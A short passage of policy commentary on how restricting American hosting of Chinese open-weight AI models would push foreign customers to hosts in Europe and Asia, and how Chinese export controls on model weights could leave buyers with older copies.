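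American hosts would lose foreign customers who wanted Chinese models to hosts in Europe and Asia. The Chinese developers would lose little, since they earn nothing from American use under permissive licences. Beijing could do more than Washington to close the gap in access between American and foreign buyers. If its draft export controls kept the strongest weights in China, buyers everywhere else would be left with the same older copies.
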